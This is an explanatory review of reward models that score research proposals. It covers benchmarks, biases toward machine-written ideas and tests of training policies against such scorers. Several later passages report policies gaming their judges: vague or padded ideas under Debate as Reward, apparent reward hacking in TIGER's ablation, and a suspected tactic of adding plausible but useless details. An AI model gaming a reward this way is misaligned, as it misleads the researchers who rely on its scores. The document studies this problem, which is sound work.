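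A developer with a record of past decisions on a task can measure how much better a learned scorer predicts them than written criteria do. If the gap is small, the criteria are the better choice because people can inspect them. If it is large and remains after the controls, it is sensible to have programs and a rubric reject answers with serious faults and the learned scorer rank the rest, so that good style can't make up for a false claim. No study here has tested this combination against a policy in training, so it needs to be compared with a gold reward, like any other reward model.

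## A worked case in scoring research ideas

The worth of a research idea becomes clear only after someone has done the research, but a reward model has to score the written proposal. Language models can now write proposals far faster than anyone can test them, so a scorer that picked out the promising ones would save a lot of work. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such scorers and a reward model of their own.

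### Turning finished papers into proposals

Few research proposals are public, so Xin and colleagues worked backwards from papers. A language model reduced each paper to a card with a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experiment plan. It then rewrote the card as a plan for future work, leaving out the results and the names the authors had given their methods. The labels for pairs of cards came from three places:

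| Label | Pairs | How the two ideas match | What makes one the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 1,580 | Same conference and research area | Its paper got in, and the other's was rejected with an average review score at least 0.5 lower |
| Citations | 827 | Same field, released within three months, similar content, neither citing the other | At least 30 citations, and at least twice as many per day |
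| Expert choice | 100 | Same topic or research question | Two AI researchers agreed on it |

The benchmark also has 549 groups of four ideas, ranked by reviews or citations.

All three labels are proxies. Reviewers read the finished paper, so a good idea can lose because of a weak experiment or clumsy writing. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier work showing that citation counts and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. Reviews and citations are also missing for ideas that nobody pursued, and the newest papers in the benchmark had had only a few months to gather citations.

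Experts who choose between research proposals can't see how the work would turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much this matters by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers an idea from a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea. Before the work, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The correlations between scores before and after were mostly weak. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model's ideas might hold up better, but reviewers would still have difficulty judging proposals.

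Xin and colleagues tested whether a paper's outcome indicates the quality of the idea on its card. Two researchers ranked the ideas in 200 pairs and groups of four, and their top choice matched the paper-based label 84.5 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but people who work in AI may recognise a well-known paper without its title, which would inflate the agreement.

Experimental results are a more direct label, at least for ideas that aim to improve a measurable score. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a paper had tested on the same benchmarks and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which did better. With a tool for finding related papers, the model picked the better method in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4 percent, while the majority vote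 of five experts scored 48.9 percent. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6 percent (21 correct), which could be luck. Experimental labels also don't show whether an improvement was worth having. Wen and colleagues tested whether the model relied on length, recency, famous laboratories and hundreds of other features. They found only slight biases but say they can't rule out spurious features.

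### General reward models and a dedicated one

Xin and colleagues ran 23 existing scorers on the whole benchmark. One was Scientific Judge, the citation-trained model from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table covers some of these scorers and gives the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly. The last two columns divide the expert pairs by who wrote the ideas.

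| Scorer | Peer review | Citations | Human against machine | Machine against machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 47.3 | 21.0 | 71.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 51.5 | 50.6 | 24.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted as a reviewer | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, same prompt | 62.8 | 57.6 | 81.0 | 91.0 |
| Scientific Judge | 51.6 | 60.6 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| IdeaReward, Llama 8B | 67.3 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
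| IdeaReward, Qwen 8B | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 |

The first two rows are general reward models, and the Skywork model led RewardBench 2. All eight general models Xin and colleagues tried scored 48 to 52 percent on review pairs and 43 to 51 percent on citation pairs. They also strongly favoured machine-written ideas. The experts usually preferred the human idea, and the general models agreed with them on only 8 to 41 percent of those pairs. A developer who used one of these models to filter a mixed pool would mostly throw out the ideas the experts wanted to keep.

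The best existing scorers reached 62.8 percent on review pairs and 60.6 percent on citation pairs. InnoEval, a search-heavy system, scored 66 percent on review pairs, but Xin and colleagues had the resources to run it on only 50 of them.

IdeaReward is a scalar reward model trained in the standard way. Of its 19,670 training pairs, 8,697 are based on reviews, 5,487 are based on citations and 5,486 are synthetic. The papers behind them are older than those in the test. Its accuracy of 67.8 percent is modest but a real improvement over the alternatives. In groups of four, the Qwen version ranked the best idea first about 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

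Perfect accuracy isn't a sensible target, because the labels are noisy. According to a figure cited by Wen and colleagues, reviewers at one of these conferences agreed on 75.8 percent of decisions in 2021.

### Simple cues and their limits

Xin and colleagues also tried three surface-only baselines, each of which follows a single rule:

| Rule | Peer review | Citations | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|
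| Prefer the longer card | 50.1 | 48.7 | 55.0 |
| Prefer the card that names more datasets | 51.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 |
| Prefer the card that names more methods to compare against | 57.0 | 44.0 | 69.0 |
| IdeaReward, Qwen 8B | 67.8 | 72.4 | 96.0 |

The paper describes the rules as close to random on review and citation pairs. That is fair for length, but counting comparison methods predicts acceptance correctly in 57 percent of 1,580 pairs, more than five standard errors above an even split. That is better than any of the eight general reward models and nearly as good as GPT-5.5. The same rule is wrong more often than right on citations, so a fixed preference for more comparison methods could not produce IdeaReward's results on both acceptance and citations.

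The three rules leave a gap of more than ten points unexplained on review pairs and a larger one on citation pairs. Some of that gap could come from cues that nobody counted, such as a fashionable subject or a familiar way of describing a contribution. Xin and colleagues do not report a classifier fitted to many surface features at once.

### Quality or authorship?

IdeaReward's scores of 98 and 100 percent on human-against-machine pairs are suspiciously high. Its training data included 826 pairs in which the human idea won by default, without anyone comparing the two. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with lists showed that a small number of one-sided pairs can be enough to create a strong preference.

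The human cards also have an unfair advantage, since they come from finished papers. One describes a plan to leave out part of a training dataset because it contains spurious correlations, which the researchers may well have discovered while doing the work. A language model asked for a new proposal has no such experience, so a scorer could identify the human card by details like this.

To test whether IdeaReward simply prefers human-written ideas, Xin and colleagues built 60 pairs in which the machine's idea was better. They took weak human ideas from uncited papers or submissions that reviewers had strongly rejected, had language models write ideas for the same research questions, and checked by hand that the machine's idea was stronger. A scorer that always prefers the human idea would get 0 percent of the pairs right. The Llama version of IdeaReward got 71.6 percent right and the Qwen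 version 76.7 percent.

So IdeaReward does more than detect authorship. It may still give authorship some weight, because the Qwen version's accuracy fell from 98 to 76.7 percent on pairs where authorship favored the worse idea. If the two sets of pairs were equally hard, the calculation used earlier for RM-Bench would give an influence of 1.39 for quality and 0.66 for authorship. The sets probably aren't equally hard, and with only 60 pairs behind the 76.7 percent, the true accuracy could easily be 65 or 86 percent.

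As with the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a good score on the reversed pairs means little unless the model also scores well on the ordinary ones. The general reward models might do well on the reversed pairs just because they favour machine-written ideas, but Xin and colleagues don't report those models' scores on these pairs.

### What citations alone teach

Scientific Judge was trained only on citation comparisons. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs of papers from the same subfield and period, and rewarded a language model for picking the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. They counted a choice as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Their best version scored 82.7 percent on held-out pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. It scored 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, after the training data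 ended.

Famous authors attract citations, so Tong and colleagues also compared papers linked to the same academic, from the same quarter and subfield. In a separate test, they compared papers on similar topics. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points in these tests, so fame and popular topics probably don't explain the whole gain. Models trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics.

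The transfer to peer review is harder to interpret. Scientific Judge chose the paper with better reviews 88.5 percent of the time in Tong and colleagues' test, but only 51.6 percent of the time in IdeaReward's. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups chose their pairs. Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom 10 percent of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, whereas Xin and colleagues accepted gaps of half a point. Telling the best submissions from the worst is much easier than what a funder usually has to do.

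That can't explain why its accuracy on citation pairs fell to 60.6 percent, because both tests required the winner to have about twice as many citations. The input is a more likely cause, since abstracts often include results and the new method's name, and the cards contain neither. Xin and colleagues also had to compress each card into an abstract and give every idea the same date. Scientific Judge may therefore predict the reception of finished papers well but judge proposals much less well.

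### Old ideas that look new

A proposal's novelty depends on what other people have already published, so nobody can establish it from the proposal alone. Xin and colleagues gave four systems 50 cards made from papers released in 2025. Although these ideas were already published, each system gave high novelty scores to between 42 and 100 percent of them.

The two systems with web search found the original paper for 14 and 48 percent of the ideas. Intern-Atlas, which searches a database of linked papers, found it for 80 percent but still rated every idea as novel. IdeaReward wasn't in this test, but it has no search tool, so anyone who uses it needs to check for earlier work separately.

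### Choosing one idea from seven

Xin and colleagues directly tested using IdeaReward to select ideas. For each of 60 topics, a language model wrote seven ideas, and IdeaReward and three other scorers each picked one. Two researchers then compared IdeaReward's pick with each of the other three.

| Rival scorer | IdeaReward's pick better | Rival's pick better | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
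| InternLM2-20B | 31 | 7 | 22 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | 10 | 28 | 0.050 |

IdeaReward's advantage over the general reward model is clear, but its advantage over GLM-5.2 is borderline, and its advantage over GPT-5.5 could be chance. If its true win rate against GPT-5.5 is 63 percent, as in this sample, reliably detecting that advantage would take about 110 comparisons that don't end in a tie, which would require more than 200 topics.

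These results are weaker than the 94 percent on machine-against-machine pairs, but they are probably a better guide to ordinary use. IdeaReward was trained on 1,271 pairs in which the stronger language model's idea was labelled better by default, so it may partly be recognising the writing of stronger models. Here one model wrote all seven ideas for a topic, which removed that cue.

The same two people supplied the expert labels and judged the selections. One had more than three years of research experience and the other had more than one. Nobody carried out the chosen ideas. Using IdeaReward to draw up a shortlist is reasonable, especially if the alternative is a general reward model, but the evidence does not yet support letting the score decide which projects get money.

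### Training a policy to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues went further and trained a policy, Scientific Thinker, against a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge. Given a paper, the policy wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of them, and each idea's reward was its share of wins:

reward = number of wins / (number of ideas − 1)

Among five ideas, one that beat three of the other four would earn 0.75. The reward is relative, so the best of five poor ideas earns as much as the best of five good ones.

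The larger trained policy beat its untrained version on 81.5 percent of test papers and on 83.0 percent of papers from after the training period, as judged by a majority vote of three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts judged the comparisons and that nobody tested the ideas.

A control experiment makes the result less striking. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, the policy still won 73.0 percent of contests on the first set of papers. Most of the gain therefore came from optimising for what an ordinary language model rates highly, which the three assessors are likely to rate highly too. The citation training added 8.5 points on those papers and 12.5 on the later ones.

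A policy can also exploit a judge of research ideas. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy when a language model decided that its idea matched a published paper's solution to the same problem. The policy produced ideas that were too long, too vague or full of irrelevant detail. Replacing the single judge with several models that argued before deciding raised the share of rewards that were deserved from 85 to 100 percent on 177 cases labelled by experts. The researchers had used those cases to choose among their designs, so the 100 percent figure is probably optimistic. The reward also gives nothing to a good idea that differs from the published one.

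### Removing the polish before scoring

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a policy from gaining reward through persuasive prose. They trained five reward models, each on the ratings of one "researcher"; two of these were PhD researchers and three were language models. Before a reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty. For example, "a transformative framework that will solve" might become "a method intended to address". A quality judge also marks the original idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each mark s lowers the idea's score by (4 − s)/4 points.

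To see what each part contributed, Gu and colleagues trained policies without it and had GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had trained the reward model, compare their ideas with those of the full system:

| Part removed | Full system preferred |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |
| Reward model | 51 of 76 |
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |

The first result could be chance (p is about 0.14), so the evidence for neutral rewriting is weak. Rewriting is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and removes a cue that has little to do with the idea. But it can't remove a fashionable topic or an invented detail, and a careless rewrite might change the idea. The quality judge mattered far more. Without it, the policy optimised a model of Terra's taste and wrote ideas that Terra liked much less than the full system's, which looks like reward hacking.

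The two PhD researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons, and either result could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues' data are also a reason to distrust language models as stand-ins for people here. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings ranked 91.7 percent of Haiku's pairs correctly, but only 54.4 and 45.8 percent of the two PhD researchers' pairs. The models trained on people's ratings didn't see the literature review, so the comparison isn't exact.

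Scoring ideas by running them removes the need for a taste model. However, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on real experimental results raised the average reward without improving the best ideas. The policy converged on simple ideas and lost diversity. This may be a poor tradeoff for research, where one excellent idea can be more valuable than many adequate ones.

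Xin and colleagues did not train a policy against IdeaReward, so we don't know how it would behave if someone did. Because IdeaReward's human-written examples come from finished papers, a policy might earn higher scores by adding precise settings, datasets and comparisons that make an untested plan look worked out. The counting rules can't rule this out. Scoring the same weak proposal with and without plausible but useless details could test whether they raise its score.
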